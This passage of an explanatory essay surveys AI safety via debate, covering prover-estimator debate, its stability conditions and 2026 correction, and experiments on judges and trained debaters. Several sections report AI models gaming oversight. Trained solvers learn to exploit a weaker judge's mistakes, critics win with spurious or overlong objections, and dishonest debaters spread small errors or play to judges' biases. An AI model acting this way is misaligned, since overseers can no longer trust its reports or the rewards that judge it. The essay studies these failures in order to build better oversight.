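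This works only if Alice cannot tell Bob's number from the kind of number under debate, and if Bob can invent a similar problem whose answer he knows. For some cryptographic puzzles, inventing one is as hard as solving the original. Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion in another way, by having one player assign probabilities to the other's subclaims.

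## Prover-estimator debate, which puts probabilities on yes-or-no claims

A debater who knows that an argument contains a false step, but not which one, can honestly say only how likely each step is to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which a prover makes the argument and an estimator only says how likely each part of it is to be true, without having to find the false step.

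### The rules

Alice, the prover, starts by answering the main question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has six steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims, each of which is either true or false.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
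4. A random source that neither player controls draws one combination from Bob's distribution. The composition rule turns it into a yes or a no for the current claim.
5. Alice gains or loses points, depending on how this result compares with the probability Bob gave earlier.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

In the last round, the judge's verdict on whether the claim is true replaces the random draw. The verdict depends on some basic facts, which a fresh copy of Alice has to state without seeing the debate, so she can't tailor them to the path it took.

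Suppose Bob gave the current claim a probability *p*, and the result is *z*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice's payoff for the round is

*w* × *a* × (*z* − *p*),

where *a* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains. The weight *w* grows by the same factor each round.

If Bob says 0.3 and Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.7*w* when the result is yes and loses 0.3*w* when it is no. If the result is yes 30% of the time, her average gain is zero. So before the last round, she gains on average only if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with the probability he gave for the claim they support. In the last round, she gains on average only if he misjudged the verdict.

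The random source draws a yes or a no using Bob's first probability, and Alice also earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.

In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose where to recurse and so had to know where the flaw was. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses, and she has to show either that Bob's probabilities are too high or that they are too low. If neither player can find a flaw, Bob wins.

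The subclaims are still binary. Bob's probabilities are his credences in them, and the composition rule receives only yes-or-no answers. Drawing those answers at random rounds the probabilities, but keeps the uncertainty that a fixed threshold would lose. A subclaim with a probability of 0.9 is false in one draw out of ten on average, instead of always counting as true.

### Ten subclaims and one hidden falsehood

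Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither player can tell which.

Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a 0.9 probability of being true, but every draw contains one false subclaim. The composition rule always returns no, so Bob is consistent with his answer on the main claim.

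Alice now has to choose a subclaim. She will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's 0.9 is off by only 0.1. If she says that 0.9 is too low and the judge checks the subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She would also average zero by saying "too high".

Alice can hide the flaw again by splitting the chosen subclaim into ten smaller ones. There is a 10% chance that she chose the false subclaim, in which case one of the ten smaller ones is false, and again nobody knows which. Each therefore has a 1% chance of being false. Bob gives each a 0.99 probability of being true, which is off by 0.01 if the one she picks is true, and her average gain is still zero. In a debate where Bob had to find the flaw, Alice would have won 99% of the time.

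This works only because Bob can say how the subclaims are related. If the random source had only ten separate probabilities of 0.9 and treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would come out true in about 35% of draws. Bob gave the main claim a probability of 0, so Alice could say this was too low and gain 0.35*w* on average. If Bob lowered each subclaim's probability to 0.5, all ten would come out true in only 0.1% of draws, but Alice could then choose any subclaim, say 0.5 was too low, and gain 0.4 on average when the judge checked it.

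### How far an error can spread

Bob can also use small errors to dishonestly deny a true claim by Alice. He spreads his error over so many subclaims that he is only slightly wrong about each, though stability limits how well this works.

Let *f* be the composition rule and *z*ᵢ the correct answer to subclaim *i*, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob's joint distribution gives that subclaim an overall probability *p*ᵢ of being true. Alice's argument is ρ-stable if every distribution Bob could give satisfies

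|P(*f* returns yes) − *f*(*z*₁, ..., *z*_q)| ≤ ρ × maxᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ|.

So if Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, his distribution gets the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. Here ρ limits how much errors in the subclaims' probabilities can affect the conclusion, as *L* did for errors in quantities.

For a conjunction of *q* true claims, ρ is *q*. Suppose Bob's distribution has exactly one false claim, chosen uniformly at random, with probability *q*ε, and none otherwise. Each claim is then false with probability ε, but the conjunction is false with probability *q*ε. Bob can't make the conjunction more likely to fail, because its probability of being false is at most the sum of the individual claims' probabilities of being false.

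A vote can be much more stable. Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. To reverse the result, Bob has to count at least ten of those 40 as unsupportive. If he picks ten at random, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being picked. He can do this with probability 4ε while being off by only ε on each study, so ρ is 4. ρ would also be 4 if 400 of 600 studies were supportive. Li and colleagues use the same two-thirds majority as an example.

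Stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used. A block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all the answers would reverse the conclusion. Each block gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of all the blocks containing any given subclaim can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under these constraints.

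In a conjunction of true claims, each claim is a block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is *q*. In the vote, every block contains at least ten of the 40 supportive studies, so the total can't exceed 40/10 = 4. These totals match the values of ρ because the weights describe Bob's best way to spread his error. If he reverses each block with probability ε times its weight, he is off by at most ε on any subclaim, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the total weight.

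### Why lying costs the estimator

Bob's error can shrink by a factor of up to ρ at each split, so the protocol multiplies the reward by ρ each time. With *d* splits, the reward's weight is 1/ρ^(*d*+1) at the opening, 1/ρᵈ in the first round, and 1 when the judge decides.

Suppose the debate about the 60 studies has one split. The opening reward is 1/16, the weight for the split is 1/4, and the weight for the judge's decision is 1. Alice truthfully says that most of the studies support the claim. The table shows her average reward against three versions of Bob, two of which lie by giving the main claim a probability of 0.2.

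| Bob's strategy | Opening | Split | Judge | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Lies about the claim, honest about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Lies about both consistently | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

If Bob becomes honest at the split, the studies show that the claim is true, and Alice wins points for saying that 0.2 was too low. If he stays consistent, his distribution must reverse the vote 80% of the time. The best he can do is give each supportive study a probability of 0.8. Alice then chooses one, and the judge confirms it. Bob's error falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but its weight rises from 1/4 to 1. Either way, he loses 0.15 more by lying than by telling the truth.

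The same cancellation happens at every further level, so Bob can't gain by putting off telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee called completeness, under which an honest Alice with a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

It also requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Irving explained that this rules out the trick of rewriting a problem in a mathematical form that always has plenty of redundant evidence, even though the debaters might be unable to evaluate any of it.

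### An estimator who doesn't know the answers

In the example of the ten subclaims, Bob knew that exactly one was false. Usually he will know less than that. But he only needs to give probabilities that Alice can't exploit, and these don't have to be correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with the notion of indistinguishability, adapted from work by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors. Alice sees a question, the subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers, which are either the true ones or a random draw from Bob's distribution. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every test Alice can run gives results that differ between the two cases by at most a small amount δ, averaged over many questions.

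Alice's method for choosing a subclaim and a direction is such a test. If it earned her much more than δ on average, it would also distinguish the true answers from Bob's draws. So if Bob passes all her tests, she can earn very little by correcting him.

The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a crude estimator and a test that it fails. The estimator's probabilities are adjusted to remove the difference that the test detects, and the process is repeated with another test until the estimator fails none. Each adjustment brings the estimator closer to the truth, so the number of adjustments is bounded. The bound depends on δ and on how many combinations of answers are possible, but not on how hard the subclaims are. The final estimator can apply all these adjustments by repeatedly consulting Alice's strategy.

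However, nobody could carry out this procedure for hard questions, because choosing each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find one.

For any strategy Alice uses, there is an estimator that keeps her average reward below

P(Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

This guarantee is called soundness. If Alice answers 80% of questions correctly, she gets at most 80% of the reward guaranteed to an honest prover, plus η, an allowance for the estimator's imperfections that a larger estimator can make smaller. She therefore loses by answering falsely, even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can find the flaws in them.

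The estimator may have to be large, though. A list of *q* subclaims has 2^*q* possible combinations of answers, and in the revised proof the estimator's size grows with 2^(3*q*). This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and more than 10⁵⁴ for 60 studies. The size also grows with 1/η², and η has to be smaller than the honest reward to be useful. These are upper limits, and an estimator may need to be much less large in practice. But they suggest that stability, which is easiest to achieve with many pieces of evidence, conflicts with keeping the estimator small, because its size rises steeply with each piece.

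Soundness also holds only on average over questions, so Alice may still win with some false answers. And it requires Alice to commit to her strategy before Bob responds, as in a Stackelberg game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

One commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. In the example with ten subclaims, she could choose the false one, say 0.9 was too high, and gain 0.9. Irving replied that the theory assumes both players have the same methods available, as they would if they were copies of one model. Letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given may help. Irving expected that if Alice were a much stronger model, she would find arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

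### Sound arguments that fail

A sound proof with many steps can lose this kind of debate. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, all correct. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is false and is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so he gives each step a probability of 0.999.

With ρ = 4 and one split, Alice earns nothing from the opening or the split, because Bob is consistent. She then chooses a step, and the judge confirms that it is correct, which earns her 0.001. An honest Bob would have given her 0.0625. So Bob does better by doubting a sound proof, and Alice can't show that he is wrong by more than 0.001 about any step.

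If one step were false and nobody could find it, the debate would look almost the same, and Alice would earn zero on average. The protocol therefore lets a debater who says "one of these claims is false, but I don't know which" win whether or not one is false. Stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety, because unstable arguments can't help Alice get away with false answers but may leave her unable to establish some true ones.

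The designers could set ρ to 1,000 to let the sound proof win, but the honest reward would then be one in a million. The table compares three kinds of argument, each split through five levels using the same composition rule.

| Each claim depends on | ρ | Number of leaves | Guaranteed honest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 claims that must both be true | 2 | 32 | 1/64 |
| 10 claims that must all be true | 10 | 100,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
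| 60 claims, of which 40 are true and more than half must be | 4 | 777,600,000 | 1/4,096 |

The protocol is far better than checking leaves at random for votes, but no better for conjunctions, where the reward shrinks at least as fast as the number of leaves grows. Even a reward of 1/4,096 is hard to notice amid random variation. When Bob is right to say 0.9, Alice's payoff for the judge's decision typically varies by about 0.3. A difference of 1/4,096 would be twice the typical random error after about six million such debates.

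Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, but she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been telling a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can already stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post.

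Irving agreed with her first comment. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, since many of them may not have thought it was only about losing good arguments.

Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. When they discuss the proof that a primality test works, for example, their knowledge of mathematics lets them quickly judge whether a step is right, but they have no such knowledge about what the factors of a huge number are. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this difference and relies only on the structure of the argument and on what Bob can say without being penalized.

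### The 2026 correction

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the definition of stability from the 2025 version of the paper. The original definition concerned Bob's conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the second study is supportive given his answer about the first. If all of these were within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers, the conclusion had to be off by less than ρε, with ρ below 1. The main theorem used ρ = 1/2, so the conclusion was supposed to be off by less than half of ε.

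This definition doesn't cover an estimator whose errors all happen together. Suppose Bob's distribution makes all 60 studies unsupportive with probability 0.05, and otherwise gets them all right. His overall probability for each supportive study is off by only 0.05, but the vote is also wrong 5% of the time, so the error hasn't shrunk.

After Bob wrongly marks one study as unsupportive, his conditional probability for the next supportive study is completely wrong. The old definition therefore placed no limit on this distribution. But Alice sees such a mistake in only 5% of draws, so she can rarely exploit it.

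The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows any pattern of errors. Bob can therefore always reverse a whole block at once, so ρ is never below 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims. The rewards have to grow to match, so the honest reward is now 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

The correction also changes how the definition applies to conjunctions. Barnes had read the 2025 definition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such an argument, but its ρ is so large that the reward almost disappears.

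In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested a way to make other arguments stable. For each judgement the argument needs, the debaters would collect many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, much as John von Neumann proposed building reliable machines from unreliable parts. This helps if the errors are independent, but under the corrected definition it doesn't make a conjunction more stable.

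For example, suppose an argument needs ten judgements to be right, and each has 60 pieces of evidence, all supporting it. Bob can choose one of the ten judgements at random and reverse half of its evidence. Each piece is then wrong in one case out of 20, so ρ is 20, compared with 10 without the votes.

### Whether stability is a fair demand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is natural when the answers depend on human judgement. They compare it to sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see how much the overall result changes, and trust a conclusion less if it depends on a single study. Li and colleagues also think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and would collapse if one of them changed.

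Stability also limits the effect of the judge's mistakes. If each judgement has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote among 60 studies will be wrong at most 4% of the time, even if the mistakes tend to happen together. For a conjunction of ten judgements, the limit is 10%.

This defence is less convincing for mathematical proofs. Proofs are extremely sensitive to error, since one false step can ruin them, but people trust them because each step can be checked very reliably. An empirical conclusion may survive the loss of one line of evidence if others support it. The demand is therefore fairer for empirical questions than for long chains of exact reasoning.

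Many practical questions have both features. A bridge is safe only if its foundations, cables and deck are all strong enough, so the overall argument is a conjunction. But inspections, calculations and load tests may all support the claim about the cables. More evidence makes each part more certain, but every part must still be true.

More evidence also helps only if it is independent. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines this weakness in the voting method from 2025. Suppose each piece of evidence has a 1% chance of being misleading. If the pieces are independent, a majority of 101 will almost never be misleading. But if they all rely on the same source, they will all be misleading 1% of the time, however many there are. Someone who checks one piece at a time will find the same error rate in both cases.

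Even a weak correlation limits what a vote can achieve. For *n* pieces of evidence, each pair of which has a correlation of *c*, the number of independent pieces that would be equally informative is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

If *c* is 0.01, this never exceeds 100, even with billions of pieces. The note suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and not relying on votes when the estimate is too high. But a prover could build up a good record before misusing it.

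Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their protocol doesn't check independence and that people would have to establish it another way. A mistake here could also affect safety. If designers replace the question of whether a claim is true with a vote on the evidence for it, even a debate that works perfectly will return the result of the vote, which may be wrong.

### The same arguments without credences

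Three months after the correction, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. Alice splits the claim and answers yes or no to every subclaim. Bob calculates ρ for her split and wins immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he chooses a subclaim at random, and the debate continues there until the judge decides a leaf.

Some subclaims matter more than others, so Bob doesn't always choose them with equal probability. He gives each subclaim a weight, keeping the total as small as possible while making the weights in every block add up to at least 1. This smallest total equals ρ. He then chooses each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

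For example, suppose a drug works if the data from its main trial are genuine and more than half of 60 other studies support it. Alice says that the data are genuine and that 40 of the studies support the drug. Bob gives the claim about the data a weight of 1, because that claim alone could reverse the conclusion, and each of those 40 studies a weight of 1/10. The weights add up to 5, so he checks the data with a probability of 1/5 and each of the 40 studies with a probability of 1/50.

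If Alice is wrong about the conclusion, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing one of them. He needs to understand the structure of the argument, but not which answers are false or how likely each one is.

This protocol works for every individual question rather than on average, and the honest strategy is best for each player whatever the other does. The probabilities only determine which subclaim Bob checks, and nobody has to state a credence. So yes-or-no answers are enough for the debaters to handle an argument whose flaw they can't locate, provided the argument is stable.

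However, a single run is guaranteed only a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false answer. With ρ = 4 and five splits, guaranteeing a 95% chance would need about 3,070 runs, and the judge would have to check a leaf in each. Alice's sound 1,000-step proof would still lose if ρ were limited to 4.

### From the proof to training

Researchers hope to use debate as one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where Irving works, sets out what debate would need for this: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough of the systems' possible behaviour. With these, debate would achieve outer alignment, meaning that training rewards what people actually want.

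The sketch also relies on continuing to train the system during use, so that it behaves as the rewards are meant to encourage. Even then, its conclusion covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake would be a disaster. Prover-estimator debate is a candidate for filling the sketch's gap on obfuscated arguments, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the sketch has many other gaps.

One of these is the quality of human input. A commenter on the account by Brown-Cohen and Irving imagined judges who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice could choose subclaims that exploit this bias, and Bob would have to disagree with the judges or contradict himself. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If biased judges would make even the full process unsafe, a better shortcut may not help, although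 some protocols might resist certain kinds of bias.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol. They used a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for both players, and later repeated the experiment with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge.

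The estimator was supposed to learn from the judge's answers and the prover from its rewards, but neither improved reliably. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed its behaviour and mostly lost points. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 even though it could read the passage.

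Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how language models learn, and deny that small models alone explain it. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the largest model they tried was still small, and training it for 120 steps took four days. They also departed from the protocol by using a Brier score to train the estimator to match the judge's answers, instead of giving it the prover's losses.

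The debates were short, and none was designed to contain a hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test whether an estimator can defeat obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou don't think the experiment refutes the protocol. They recommend first checking that the judge is consistent and that the prover can split a claim sensibly, then training the estimator by itself before the two players compete.

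## What experiments with two-answer debates show

Most debate experiments are simpler than the one Guan and Hou ran. Researchers usually take a multiple-choice question, keep the correct option and one wrong option, and assign one to each debater. The judge reads the whole debate and says how likely each option is to be correct. The judge's and debaters' scores often depend on this credence.

In a two-answer debate, the question is binary because exactly one option is correct, but the verdict is graded because the judge can assign the winning option a credence of 55% or 95%. These experiments can show how well judges assign credences to yes-or-no claims. They provide little evidence about answers that can be nearly right, because the design excludes them.

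### Debates about short stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debating team, could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. Each question originally had four options, and the researchers kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

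A judge who gave the correct option probability *p*, after asking for *t* extra rounds, scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

Each debater scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave their option. These payoffs aren't zero-sum, and both debaters benefit from keeping the judge undecided. If the judge ends at 50%, both score −1. If the judge is equally likely to end at 95% or 5%, each averages about −2.2. Giving each debater their own score minus the opponent's would remove this shared incentive.

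The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with language models as the debaters. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
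|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

These figures are for choosing between two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To answer one of the original four-option questions, someone could hold a knockout tournament, where the correct option would have to win two debates. If the judge is right 84% of the time and the debates are independent, the correct option would win both about 71% of the time. The real figure might be higher, since the other wrong options were less tempting.

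Judges can also usually choose the right answer and still state poor credences. With GPT-4 as the debater, or with a single adviser, judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right 74% to 80% of the time, but their average scores were between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start. The penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of this. Most of the loss came from confident mistakes, since a judge who gives the wrong option 95% loses 4.3 points.

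Judges of human debates scored −0.89 on average, but they too were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. At that accuracy, a judge who reports 88% confidence scores −0.53 on average, and one who reports 99% scores −0.81.

The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were underconfident, perhaps partly because they couldn't report confidence above 95%. Their confidence ratings were still useful. When the researchers dropped every verdict with a confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. With plain yes-or-no verdicts, the researchers couldn't have known which ones to drop.

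Both studies used questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, which should have removed most of the ambiguous ones. Even so, the debaters in the 2023 study rated the official answer as completely arguable in 10% of cases and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%. Michael and colleagues therefore asked judges which option the question's author had marked as correct. This gives even a bad question a right answer, but there is no answer key when someone asks an AI system a vague question. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may then need to ask the person what they meant before committing to an answer.

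### Letting a debater choose a side

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) turned nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and images, into two-option debates. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

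They also studied "open debate", in which one debater chooses an option and the other has to defend the remaining one. Judges noticed a wrong choice much more often than they did with a single adviser who had chosen freely, but they did slightly worse when the choice was right.

This is a limited test of free choice, because the researchers reused debates in which they had assigned the sides. They counted a debater as having chosen its side if that side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. Because the debaters never made a choice during the debate, the results can't show whether choosing changes how they argue. Even with a free choice, a debater would have had only two options.

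Other researchers trained debaters to win. An early attempt at Anthropic in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did improve it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters again argued assigned sides of two-option questions about stories.

### When confidence misleads

More recent studies report mixed results on judges' credences. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges stated their confidence before and after hearing the arguments. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so the judges started slightly worse than that and were slightly better after debate.

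Dropping uncertain verdicts helps only if confident judges are right more often. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested human judges on debates manipulated to exploit common biases. Of the 297 people who judged these debates, 86 reported high confidence, and fewer than half of those were right. Confidence made no meaningful difference to accuracy, so keeping only the confident verdicts would not have helped. Familiarity with the bias didn't protect judges either.

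A judge's existing beliefs can matter more than the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers induced a sound belief in some judges and a mistaken one in others. Judges with the sound belief had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% to 89% of the time. For judges with the mistaken belief, the figure was only 10% to 37%, below the 50% expected if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

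A judge's confidence in an answer rose by 10 points when the answer agreed with the induced belief, but by only 3.5 points when it was correct. If that confidence sets the reward, a debater may earn more by telling judges what they already believe than by telling the truth. A yes-or-no verdict would not remove this problem, because judges could still choose the answer that fits their beliefs.

Debaters are poor at stating credences too. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked ten language models for their chance of winning policy debates. Before seeing the other side's arguments, models facing a different model gave themselves an average chance of 73%, and those in standard debates against a copy of themselves gave 64%. If exactly one side wins, the two sides' chances must average 50%. Human college debaters in an earlier study averaged 65%. This is a bad sign for any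 form of debate that relies on the debaters' credences, although predicting a judge's verdict is a different task from estimating whether a subclaim is true.

### Open answers, yes-or-no disputes

In 2026, several teams stopped supplying the two answers and used a proposer and a critic instead. The proposer can write any answer, such as a computer program or a solution to a mathematics problem, but the debate is still about a yes-or-no question, whether that answer is correct.

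Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried this on programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and allowed the critic to agree with the answer. They added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), where they also explain that they gave up on debates between two proposed answers because neither debater is rewarded for engaging with the other if the judge scores each only on the quality of its final answer.

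The researchers scored each judge by averaging the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of incorrect answers it rejected. Judges scored 6 to 14 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, with no clear difference in the other three.

Plain accuracy would have been misleading here. Each side is right half the time when two options have assigned sides, but a model that writes its own answer may be right much more often. One judge in these experiments agreed with every answer a single adviser gave, so it was right 60.8% of the time, exactly as often as the adviser. In a two-option debate, the same accuracy would suggest that the judge had learned something. Researchers therefore can't compare accuracy across the two designs to find out which form of answer works better.

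Yes-or-no verdicts also make it hard to pick the best of many answers, because good answers can tie. Suppose a judge would accept one answer 90% of the time and another 95%. If the judge votes five times on each, there is a 46% chance that both get five yes votes. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* avoids such ties by reading the judge's probability of a "yes" directly from the language model. On 28 programming, logic and proof problems, adding a critic generally improved the answers that this score selected. Choosing the most effective of many criticisms added almost no further improvement.

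### Training on a share of the votes

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of votes accepting it. If six of the eight votes accepted a solution, the model that wrote it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

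Averaging the votes makes the reward less noisy. If the judge accepts a solution 75% of the time, a single vote has a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the average of eight votes has one of about 0.15. A reward of 0.75 means that the judge accepted the solution in six of the eight votes, not that the solution is three-quarters correct. The reward may not match the judge's credence either, since a judge who is 60% sure of a solution each time might accept it in all eight votes.

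The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The critic mattered more later in training, when the model without one learned to exploit the judge's mistakes and its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to the peak.

The critic learned to object to ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won it a few of the eight votes, but rarely a majority. The graded reward therefore reinforced a tactic that would have earned almost no reward under a majority verdict. Kenton and colleagues report no training run with majority verdicts, so it isn't clear whether the critic would have dropped the tactic or found a better way to win.

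Allowing draws in preliminary debates gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic. In a separate test without debate, the judge saw two solutions and chose the one it thought better, which received 1 while the other received 0. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. This is some evidence against asking which solution is better instead of whether a solution is correct, at least when a problem has a definite answer and nobody criticises either solution.

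The judge in the main experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. This weakens one advantage of debate, because a critic who finds a false step has not shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem again. In a debate by decomposition, a false step would normally be enough for the critic to win.

The critics also had a limit of 50 to 150 words. Without one, they won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with another 2026 study's, in which the answers became more accurate but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes countering such behaviour with rules from competitive human debating.

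### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of requiring yes-or-no answers. Some studies use several answer formats, but each format is used for different questions. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), for example, uses yes-or-no answers for contract clauses and for one set of general questions, and four or ten options for tests of academic knowledge. If the results differ, the cause could be the subject, the difficulty or the number of options.

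The larger gap is that the judges in almost all these experiments read the whole debate instead of settling one small part of it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this difference from the original proposal. However accurate its judges are, an experiment can't test whether binary answers keep an error traceable if nobody follows a claim down to a leaf.

A suitable experiment could use 1,024 photographs, each with trees covering part of the image. The debaters would dispute how many photographs are more than half covered in one version, and the average share covered in the other. In both versions, they would halve the collection ten times, leaving one photograph for the judge to examine. The photographs, the debaters and the skill the judge needs would be the same, but the judge would answer yes or no in the first version and give a percentage in the second.

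Suppose the judge can't notice an error of up to 3 percentage points. A dishonest debater can then add 3 points to almost every photograph and overstate the average by about 3 points. In the yes-or-no version, they can safely lie only about photographs that are between 47% and 50% covered. If few photographs fall in that range, the yes-or-no version should be much harder to cheat in. But if coverage is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about 3% of the photographs fall in that range, and the debater can also overstate the proportion by about 3 points. The experimenters could test this prediction by varying the number of borderline photographs and checking whether the advantage of yes-or-no answers disappears as that number rises.

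The form of the verdict needs a separate test. Researchers could give the same finished debates to two groups of judges, ask one group for a yes or no and the other for a probability, and compare the share of yeses in the first group with the average probability in the second. This would show which method gives better estimates. To learn which method trains better debaters, they would have to train separate debaters with each, because the reward changes how debaters argue.

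Both tests need questions with known answers, but known answers are hard to find for the vague questions that make binary answers awkward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's shorter account of the Gemini experiment, suggests using a more powerful model's judgement in place of the truth when training smaller models on such tasks. But if that model has to answer yes or no to a question that has no yes-or-no answer, its verdict can't show whether the restriction did any harm.
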